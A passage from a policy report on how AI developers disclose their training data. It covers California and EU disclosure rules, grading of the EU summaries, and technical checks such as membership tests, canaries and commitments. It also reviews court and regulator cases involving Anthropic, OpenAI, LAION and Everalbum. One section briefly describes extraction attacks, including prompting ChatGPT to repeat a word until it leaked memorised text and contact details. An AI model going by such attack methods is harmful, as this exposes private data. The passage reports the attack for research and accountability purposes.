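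Johnston ran Anthropic's statement through an AI detector, which classified all of it as machine-written. Johnston also gave Claude the text of the law and asked it to write a deliberately vague statement for an imaginary AI company. The results resembled Anthropic's statement, and some phrases were nearly identical. If a writer who knows nothing about a company's data can produce much the same statement, readers can learn very little about the data from it. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's statement may be the best among its peers.

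Smaller companies have been no more specific. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes the purpose of its datasets by referring to the company's mission to unite "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". By Bovens's standard, this is publicity. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thought many developers had been waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish first and would probably base their own statements on those two. Because there was no template and no regulator to ask for more, the first companies to comply could largely decide how much detail was enough. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) likewise predicted that compliance would centre on broad descriptions.

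### The EU summaries

Developers were much slower to respond to the EU's duty, which applied from 2 August 2025. That December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models in the EU since the duty took effect without any meaningful summary. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that a search of developers' websites, model pages and technical reports had found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

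In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard attributes most of the gaps to timing, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That cannot explain the delay for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, or Gemini 3, which followed in November. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were exploiting the year in which the Commission could not yet enforce the rule.

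The dates on the later documents fit that suspicion. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. GPT-6 Astra came out after that, and OpenAI finished its summary the day before release. The approaching penalties seem a better explanation for this timing than a need for more time. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, but small open projects had already published their summaries by then.

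The template did draw out more than the California law, as OpenAI's two documents show:

| Subject | California statement, all systems | EU summary, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Public datasets | No names | Common Crawl by name, others by description |
| Start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013, for crawled data |
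| Users' data | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, partly from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Websites crawled | No names | Kinds of site, no names |

The last row matters most to the novelist. The template requires a large provider to list the top 10% of the domains it crawled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only categories there, such as "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) fills the field with "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Google also names no public dataset, and says its crawlers are for building search indexes, other product-specific crawls and "analysis", without mentioning model training.

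OpenAI avoided the question of licensing in another way. The form asks whether the provider has signed commercial licences with rightsholders, and Google's copy offers the answers yes and no. OpenAI ticked a third box, marked "Other", and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to content.

### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues built a method for comparing these documents. They broke the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it gave contact details. Assessors score each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partial and 0 if insufficient, then multiply the score by a weight for the question's importance. They average the results into two marks, which they convert to letters from A+ to F. The transparency mark covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the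 usefulness mark covers whether people can find and understand it.

The first round covered five documents. The document for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the EU summary. Where the assessors expected Microsoft to say whether it had used public data, it instead wrote that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

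By late 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project had found 80 training-data summaries and graded 64. Only 15 earned a B or better for transparency, and 27 earned a D+ or worse for usefulness. No graded summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI scored above a C+ for either.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
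| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. The assessors had the documents but not the training data, so a clear, complete and false summary could earn an A. The grades also favour developers with simple answers. Bria AI scored well partly because it trained only on licensed material, for which the template requires little detail. One assessor graded each document and the other checked the grades, so their lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that two people working separately would agree. These weaknesses don't explain the wide gap between Apertus and the leading companies, and anyone can confirm its main cause by checking whether each summary includes a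 list of domains.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for. It calls this analysis preliminary, and some entries are disputable. For example, the list includes a lightweight version of Gemini 3.1, which Google says its Gemini 3 Pro summary covers. The Commission could settle whether one summary may cover a whole family of models, but the researchers can only note the disagreement.

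Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four providers that had clearly published summaries to discuss the findings. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time the paper was written. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account next time. When the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) published a summary for Apertus 1.5 in July, the researchers' lab gave it a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the original.

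### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. Shen and colleagues, three of whom helped to create the index, count ten indicators about data in the original version. For example, developers earn points for disclosing the data's size and composition, how they processed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.

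| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

In 2023 the ten developers satisfied only about a fifth of the data indicators. Scores rose in 2024 largely because developers gave the researchers information they had not previously published, but the industry remained secretive about copyright and access to data. In 2025 training data was again among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

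The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in developers' behaviour, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators, including some on how developers acquire data, and assessed companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. It also appeared just before California's law took effect and before the large developers published their EU summaries, so it cannot show what either law achieved. Shen and colleagues add that an index makes companies easy to compare, but that it is unclear how each indicator would help with copyright or privacy.

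### What a reader can check without the data

Some statements can be checked against other documents. In its EU summary, OpenAI names one crawler, GPTBot, and gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, but the company did not exist until December 2015. It may mean the age of the pages, or may be counting copies that somebody else made. In its California statement, OpenAI writes that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021, although it had released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The 2021 date makes sense only if OpenAI means the later systems, which the law covers. Both discrepancies may have innocent explanations, but AB 2013 gives nobody in California an explicit right to ask for them.

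Anthropic's California statement mentions "billions" of tokens, whereas its EU summary for Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion. Johnston noticed that the California statement left out the printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned. The EU summary mentions "acquired physical texts", which probably refers to those books. Anthropic seems to have disclosed more in response to the EU form's specific fields than to California's open request for a "high-level summary".

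Website owners can test some claims about crawling. In its notice on model training, Anthropic states that its crawler, ClaudeBot, does not open password-protected pages and respects robots.txt, a file in which an owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. An owner can compare that file with the server's log of visits. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that GPTBot uses, so an owner can tell its visits from those of other crawlers using its name. But the log does not identify a crawler that conceals its name, and it cannot show whether a developer got the same page from another source's copy, such as Common Crawl.

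Most of the yes-or-no answers still cannot be checked this way. Maynard, who compared eleven EU summaries, notes that no outside body confirms them and that the template requires developers to state whether they used a source, but not how much data came from it. A company that trained mostly on licensed books and one that licensed a single archive would both tick yes. The size bands no longer distinguish between developers either, since SmolLM3, a small open model, falls in the same top band for text as the largest commercial systems.

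### Membership tests on the finished model

A membership test is a method for judging whether a given item was in a model's training data. The usual approach relies on the tendency of a model trained to predict the next token to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Suppose a model gives the four words of a phrase from a novel probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Their product is about 0.45. If a comparable phrase from an unpublished novel gets 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the product is 0.018, about 25 times smaller. The tester sets a threshold and flags any text that scores above it.

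A phrase can also be predictable because it is a cliché, so better tests partly account for this. One compares the model's score with that of a second model that was not trained on the text. Another, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses only the least probable words in the passage, because a text outside the training data usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

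These tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to a text supplied by the tester. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold these probabilities. The signal is also weak, because most pages may appear only once or twice among the trillions of tokens used to train a large model. In 2024, Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several tests on language models whose training data was public, and found that in most settings the tests barely did better than guessing.

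Even if a regulator could compel a developer to supply the probabilities, they would still be a weak signal. A regulator with that power would do better to ask for the training data and search it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better test than these would give misleading results if a developer had used few of the works tested. Suppose a publishers' association tests 10,000 works, of which a developer used 100. The test catches 60% of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag 60 works that the developer used and 99 that it did not.

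| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not used | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 159 | 9,841 | 10,000 |

Of the 159 flags, 60 are correct, or 38%. An author who accused the developer because the test flagged their book would more likely than not be wrong, even though the test wrongly flags only 1% of unused books. There are so many unused books here that the false flags outnumber the correct ones.

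The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many works the developer used. If it had used 5,000 of the 10,000, there would be 3,000 true flags and 50 false ones, so 98% of flags would be correct. The developer knows how many it used and the author doesn't, so a developer that argues in its defence that flags are unreliable should have to show how much of the collection it used.

Johnston makes a similar mistake about the AI detector. Its makers claim that it wrongly flags one human-written text in 10,000, and Johnston concludes that Anthropic's statement is about 99.99% likely to be machine-written. But that probability also depends on how common machine-written company documents are. If only 100 in 10,000 were machine-written and the detector caught 60 of them, it would also wrongly flag about one human-written document, so about 98% of the flagged documents would be machine-written.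 Because the claimed error rate is so low, Johnston's broader conclusion that the statement was probably machine-written still holds.

The publishers' test is more useful for the collection as a whole. If the developer had used none of the 10,000 works, the association would expect about 100 flags, and usually between 80 and 120. The total of 159 is therefore good evidence that the developer used some of the works, though it does not show which ones. This conclusion depends on the association's estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1.6% rather than 1%, the test would produce about 160 flags even for a developer that had used none of the works.

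Measuring the test's false-alarm rate requires works that the developer certainly did not use. Books published after the model's release meet this requirement, but the model will predict their new names and events poorly simply because they are new. The test will therefore seldom flag these books, and its false-alarm rate for older books will look lower than it is.

### Getting a model to reproduce its training data

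Extraction requires only ordinary access to a model. In the simplest version, the tester supplies the opening of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. If it reproduces a page of an obscure novel, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted text by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever. After many repetitions, it began to produce other text, including people's contact details. By comparing the output with a large collection of web pages, they identified more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages at a cost of about $200.

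Getting a model to reproduce a book is evidence that the developer trained on it, but an author who tries and fails learns almost nothing about whether it did. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model can retain a text without reproducing it on request. Developers can also train a model to refuse such requests or filter its output.

A language model that completes a passage word for word may not have been trained on that passage. In a 2025 experiment, reported in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Ken Liu and his co-authors found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every training example containing them, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed some of the passages.

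Whether a dataset contains a passage depends on how "contains" is defined. The common definition uses overlap in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. With n set at 50, a search finds any document that shares 50 consecutive tokens with the passage. It misses a copy with a spelling mistake every 40 tokens, and it misses two documents that each hold a different fragment of fewer than 50 tokens. A model can learn from both documents and reassemble the passage.

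A developer that finds no copy of a novel in its data may therefore be telling the truth under one definition, even if its model can recite the novel. For the same reason, an inspector who searches the data for exact phrases could miss that the novel was used. Authors may search this way in OpenAI's data, which a US court allowed them to inspect. Liu and his co-authors showed that someone could deliberately build a dataset that does not contain a chosen text but still trains a model to complete it. Many of the cases in their experiment involved near-duplicates, so a recited page is still good evidence that the developer trained on the book or something very close to it, but weaker evidence of which copy it used.

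### Planted markers

A canary is a unique item that someone plants in a text so that it can be recognised later. Mapmakers similarly used to draw streets that did not exist to catch rivals who copied their maps. An author who plants a canary no longer has to guess the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a novelist generates 1,000 random strings of letters, picks one by lot and hides it throughout her website. She keeps the other 999 private. After a developer releases a model, she measures the probability it assigns to each string. If the model was not trained on text from her site, the planted string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable and causing a false alarm. She doesn't need to know anything about the developer's other data to calculate this, because she chose the string at random.

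In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia tested whether markers placed in documents can show that a model was trained on them. Longer markers and more repetitions made detection easier. They also tested random-looking codes that already appeared in the training data of BLOOM, an open model, and could detect these reliably only when a code occurred at least 90 times. The method could therefore work for a newspaper with thousands of articles, but probably not for an author with a single web page.

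An author has to plant a canary before the developer copies the text, so canaries are no help with books that are already in a dataset. A developer that removes duplicates and strings of nonsense may delete the canary by accident, and one that wants to hide its sources can delete it on purpose. The usual test also needs the model's probabilities. Shen and colleagues describe canaries as a potentially indisputable sign of use, but say researchers still have to make them harder to remove and easier to detect.

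### Commitments made before training

Authors can use the methods above without the developer's help. A cryptographic commitment requires the developer's cooperation but can prove something about the data itself. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

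The developer first computes a fingerprint for each document. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one remains. It publishes that last fingerprint before training begins. If a court later demands the dataset, an expert can repeat the calculation. A developer that had removed a collection of pirated books after a lawsuit began could no longer reproduce the published fingerprint.

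The pairing also lets the developer prove that one document is in the set without handing over the rest. The developer supplies the document and the fingerprints that its own was combined with at each step up. Ten billion pages take 34 steps, because 2^34 is the first power of 2 above ten billion. Each step adds a 32-byte fingerprint, so the fingerprints total about a kilobyte. This would suit a request system like AB 412's.

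A commitment does not prove that the developer trained the model on the committed data and nothing else. The developer could publish a fingerprint of a respectable dataset and train on a larger one. Researchers have proposed that developers either supply a mathematical proof that each step of training used only the committed data or train inside sealed hardware that certifies which program ran on which data. Shen and colleagues present both as directions for research. *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* (Fang et al., 2023) describes serious weaknesses in an earlier scheme for proving how a developer trained a model.

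Commitments are also unsuitable for some questions because they identify only exact copies. Two scans of the same novel that differ by one character have unrelated fingerprints, so a developer could truthfully report that the author's file is absent even though its training data included another copy. A commitment must be made before training, so it can't be used to check models already on sale.

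### Which statements must be taken on trust

| Statement | Who can question it | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| "We have completed the template" | Any reader | Whether a field is empty or evasive |
| "Our crawler obeys robots.txt" | A site's owner, from the server's log | Breaches by visitors using the crawler's own name or addresses |
| "We did not use this book" | Its author, by extraction or a canary | Sometimes that the denial is false, never that it is true |
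| "Our data may include copyrighted works" | Nobody | Nothing, because any dataset would fit |
| "We used ten trillion tokens" | Someone with the developer's records | The size, if the records are genuine |
| "These are all our sources" | Someone with the data and the training records | Omissions, if the inspector knows what to look for |
| "We had a licence" or "we paid our labellers fairly" | Regulators, suppliers or workers | The truth, from contracts, pay records and witnesses |

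The most specific statements are the riskiest for a developer to make. If a model recites one page of a text, that can refute a flat denial that it was trained on the text, and one log entry can refute a promise about crawling. No test could contradict a statement that the training data "may include" something. OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements in California consist largely of such sentences, which is a reason for a law to ask for definite answers as well as more detail.

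Outsiders have to ask the developer about most of what the table's last three rows cover, and those who have tried have had little success. Researchers at two Californian universities used the state's privacy law to request their personal data from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, none of the responses addressed their question about AI training data. Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, reported that an OpenAI representative had urged California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set.

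The European Commission's AI Office is in a stronger position. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, and that the commissioner responsible did not name the companies. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. For checking statements about licences and pay, these channels may matter more than any technical test, because the people who signed the contracts or did the labelling already know whether the statements are true.

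## Cases in which developers had to answer for their training data

A few developers have had to reveal more about their training data than they chose to publish. In some cases outsiders already had the data, and in others a court or regulator could make the company hand it over.

### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022 as a free index of 5.85 billion web images. Each entry has a caption and a link, which developers follow to collect the image. Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset.

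According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory received a tip in September 2023 from another researcher, who had seen keywords suggesting child sexual abuse material in a public dataset from LAION. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the linked images with those of known abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected entries, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). LAION withdrew the dataset the day before Stanford published its findings, citing "an abundance of caution".

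The information phase was unusually complete because LAION had already published the whole index, but the deliberation phase hardly took place. LAION had claimed that "rigorous filters" removed illegal content. It remained unclear how the images got past them, and LAION did not answer Fortune's further questions. Bovens might accept the researchers and the press as a forum, since bad publicity can be a consequence, but Lindberg's definition excludes them because they could not penalise LAION for its silence. LAION probably withdrew the index less from embarrassment than because distributing such images is a crime in most countries.

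In 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues found pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, a smaller dataset than LAION-5B, but LAION kept it online until December 2023, when it withdrew both. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reported that LAION had reissued LAION-5B after removing thousands of links. The new version could not change copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on them.

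Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) called the case an extreme example of developers not having or sharing clear records of their training material. But LAION had shared far more than most developers do, so Thiel could search its data. If the 3,226 entries he found were the only ones, they made up about one in 1.8 million, and an auditor given only a random sample of 10,000 entries would have had roughly a 1 in 180 chance of seeing one. A company with the same images in a private dataset could have passed that audit.

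### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. One of their leads was a 2021 research paper in which Anthropic mentioned taking some of its training text from the Pile, a public collection that included nearly 200,000 pirated books.

The rest came out through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup set out what the authors' lawyers had learned. Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It had later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

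The two sides also agreed, in a *Joint Stipulation* on inspection (2025), that the lawyers would inspect the training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access, with a file listing what the data contained. No disclosure law requires a developer to give an author's representative anything comparable.

Discovery revealed Anthropic's reasons as well as its actions. Alsup wrote that the company could have bought books from many places, and quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". A company would be unlikely to give that explanation in a public summary.

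Alsup held that training on the books was fair use and that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also lawful, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later bought some of the books it had first copied illegally, but Alsup wrote that this "will not absolve it of liability for the theft" (quoted in Kochetkov). The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had reproduced their books for users, so the case concerned only the company's own conduct.

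The remaining claim was expensive because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The settlement covers 482,460 works, so damages could have reached about $72 billion. At $750 a work, the usual minimum, they would have been about $362 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a work before costs, and the case ended without a trial.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved Anthropic's settlement with authors in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026). By then, rightsholders had claimed more than 91% of the works covered, and the owners of only 1,802 works had opted out in time. Class members gave up claims over past copying and training but kept the right to sue over what Claude produces and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onward.

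The first round of payments in Bartz v. Anthropic allotted about $2,203.56 to each of 449,731 claimed works, according to class counsel's *Status Report* (2026). *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that payments were reaching authors in the last week of November. It also reported that the default split gives half to the publisher of a traditionally published book, which would leave the author about $1,100 from the first round. Anthropic still owed $450 million plus interest. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) reported that the company's stock market listing had made this due within 30 days.

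Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate libraries, as *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* explains. It did not have to destroy any model, which is consistent with Alsup's view that the training was lawful.

The most useful result of these cases for a novelist who wants to know whether a developer copied her book may be the search page on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, where she can look up a title in the list of works. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to let people check whether a particular work is in their training data. The search page comes close to this, but it shows which works Anthropic downloaded, not necessarily which ones it trained on.

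The list is also far from complete. It is about 7% as long as the tally of seven million downloads, though many of those were duplicates. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office, so if the novelist never registered her book, she gets neither money nor an answer. When some authors with unregistered books objected, the court replied that the settlement did not affect their claims and that people outside the class had no standing to object.

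### The suits against OpenAI

Paul Tremblay and another novelist sued OpenAI in San Francisco in June 2023. Their complaint relied partly on OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which named two collections of training data, Books1 and Books2, and gave their sizes in tokens. From those sizes, the novelists estimated that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, and they argued that only pirate libraries offered so many.

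In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let the authors' lawyers see its training data in a secure room at its headquarters, on a computer without internet access. The company had never before allowed an outside party to do this, according to Futurism. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a magistrate judge had adopted the agreed rules.

The court later ordered OpenAI to produce all of one dataset, English Colang. OpenAI had proposed a limit of 20,000 words, arguing that full production would be burdensome and less secure. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains that the court let the company keep the dataset's size and technical specifications under seal. The authors' lawyers therefore got the data, but the public did not learn its size, which California's law would let a developer state as a range.

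Inspection can go wrong when the developer being inspected runs the computers. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, searched training data on computers that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024, its lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results, apparently by accident, and that they would have to repeat about a week's work.

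In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen suits, including Tremblay's and the Times's, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The biggest dispute over evidence in the combined case concerned what ChatGPT had told its users. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million chats with users' identifying details removed. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that the company then wanted to hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works.

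Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. She reasoned that other chats could also bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains. She thought the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to protect users' privacy. Judge Stein upheld her orders in January 2026.

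The full sample is needed to estimate how often the model reproduces articles verbatim. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expert later found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats. That is about one in 830,000, a rate that would produce 24,000 such outputs across 20 billion chats. The figure depends on how the expert defined a verbatim output, and the full brief is under seal. It also measures only how often the model recites articles, not how many OpenAI copied. Kochetkov adds that the court accepted OpenAI's own tool for removing personal details, so OpenAI also decided how to clean the evidence it held.

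OpenAI deleted two datasets, Books1 and Books2, before any of the authors' suits against it began. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* reports that the datasets came from books downloaded from Library Genesis, and that OpenAI gave "non-use" as the reason for deleting them. When the authors asked for the internal discussions about the deletion, OpenAI withheld them, saying they were confidential communications with its lawyers.

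Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived attorney-client privilege over its discussions about deleting pirated books. Stein reversed her in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the company "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege". Even a forum that can compel testimony may therefore not learn why a developer destroyed a dataset. A company that discusses sensitive data choices mainly with its lawyers will leave fewer documents that a court can read.

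After three years, OpenAI has had to supply a great deal of information and answer many questions, but the court has not yet decided whether its copying was lawful. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked Judge Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

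### Regulators in Italy and the United States

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' details, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It saw no legal basis for using personal data on such a scale to train the model, and objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and began talks with the authority.

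The Garante then required OpenAI to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, choose a legal basis it could defend, and let people object, including people who had never used ChatGPT. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had made many of these changes. The Garante could shut a product out of an entire national market, which few other forums can do, and in less than a month it had demanded an explanation, assessed it and obtained changes.

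The formal penalty was less durable. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that the company had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The regulator therefore had to justify its own decision to another forum, the court. The most visible change for the public had come three years earlier.

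The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has gone further than the Garante by making companies delete models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had also combined millions of faces from users' pictures with public datasets to build face-recognition technology that it sold to businesses.

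A settlement that the FTC finalized in 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. The company paid no fine. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar remedy on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty.

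Deleting a model removes the benefit of the misconduct, which a fine may not do. It also avoids the difficulty of removing individual items from a finished model. But deleting a larger model destroys more, and the Everalbum and WW models were small compared with a system such as ChatGPT. If the data at issue made up only a tiny part of the training, a regulator might hesitate to destroy a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Developers of the largest models may therefore have the least reason to fear this remedy.

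The deliberation phase was also less visible in the FTC cases than in the copyright suits. FTC staff question companies in private, and both cases ended in settlements. The public can read the complaints and orders, but not the companies' answers.

### What started each case

| Case | Forum | Information | Questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Researchers and the press, informally | Anyone could download the index | LAION chose which to answer | Withdrawal, then a reissue |
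| Bartz v. Anthropic | A federal court | Documents, testimony and an inspection | Lawyers and a judge, until the settlement | $1.5 billion and destruction of the pirated files |
| Suits against OpenAI | Federal courts | Inspections and 20 million chats | Lawyers and judges, except where privilege applies | None yet for the copying |
| Garante and OpenAI | The regulator, then a court in Rome | OpenAI's replies to the regulator | The regulator, then the court | Four weeks offline, new notices and rights to object; the court annulled the fine |
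| FTC and Everalbum | The regulator | An investigation | FTC staff, in private | Deletion of photos and models |

Public information started the LAION case and helped to start two of the others. Thiel needed nothing from LAION beyond what it had already published. Bartz and Tremblay each began with a few details in a research paper, but most of the important information came later, through compelled disclosure. In Bartz, for example, Anthropic's paper led the plaintiffs to the Pile, but they needed discovery to learn about the seven million downloads.

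The Times relied partly on ChatGPT's output. Its complaint included many examples of the chatbot reproducing the newspaper's articles almost word for word. The Garante acted on its own initiative after the data breach. NBC News reported in 2019 that Everalbum was using customers' photos to train face-recognition software, well before the FTC announced its complaint against the company.

All of these cases started before the disclosure duties in the EU and California applied, so none began with a legally required summary. *xAI v. Bonta* concerns whether California can require a summary, so it does not show what anyone can do with one. The other cases suggest that a summary could help if it gave specific details, because the name or size of a collection can be enough for an outsider to persuade a court to hear a case. A description such as "publicly available data" would have given Bartz and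 Tremblay nothing to investigate.

### Whether liability discourages disclosure

The same examples give a developer a reason to leave such details out. OpenAI published the sizes of its book collections, and authors cited them when they sued it. Anthropic named the Pile as training data, and authors cited that in their suit. Meta named a collection of pirated books in its February 2023 paper on the Llama model, and authors sued it that July.

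Developers became less open over this period. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose how it had built the dataset, and in its paper on Llama 2 that July, Meta described the data only in general terms. But the timing does not prove that lawsuits were the cause. OpenAI published its report three months before Tremblay sued and attributed the omission to competition and safety. Meta released Llama 2 less than two weeks after the authors sued it, so it may well have settled on the wording beforehand. Both companies could have foreseen such suits, since programmers had already sued OpenAI, along with GitHub and Microsoft, and artists had sued other AI developers. But both also had rivals who wanted to know their methods.

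The suit against Meta provides more direct evidence. Documents the court unsealed in 2025 included an internal warning that press coverage of Meta's use of a dataset it knew to be pirated could weaken its position with regulators. This evidence comes from one company, and the worry was about regulators as well as damages, but it shows that staff considered legal trouble when they thought about what outsiders might learn.

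Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure laws give developers a powerful incentive to stay silent about their sources, but do not measure it. Suppose a developer has pirated 10,000 registered novels and would owe $3,000 for each if their authors sued and won. It puts the chance of a successful suit at 80% if it names the source and 5% if it does not. Its expected cost is then $24 million if it discloses and $1.5 million if it stays silent, a difference of $22.5 million.

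California's penalty of up to $2,500 per violation would hardly affect this calculation unless a court counted a very large number of violations, but the EU's fines could. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so, ignoring the exchange rate, even an 8% chance of that fine would outweigh the saving. However, the incentive to hide misconduct grows with its scale. If the developer had pirated 500,000 novels, silence would save it more than $1.1 billion, and even a certain fine of €300 million would not outweigh that.

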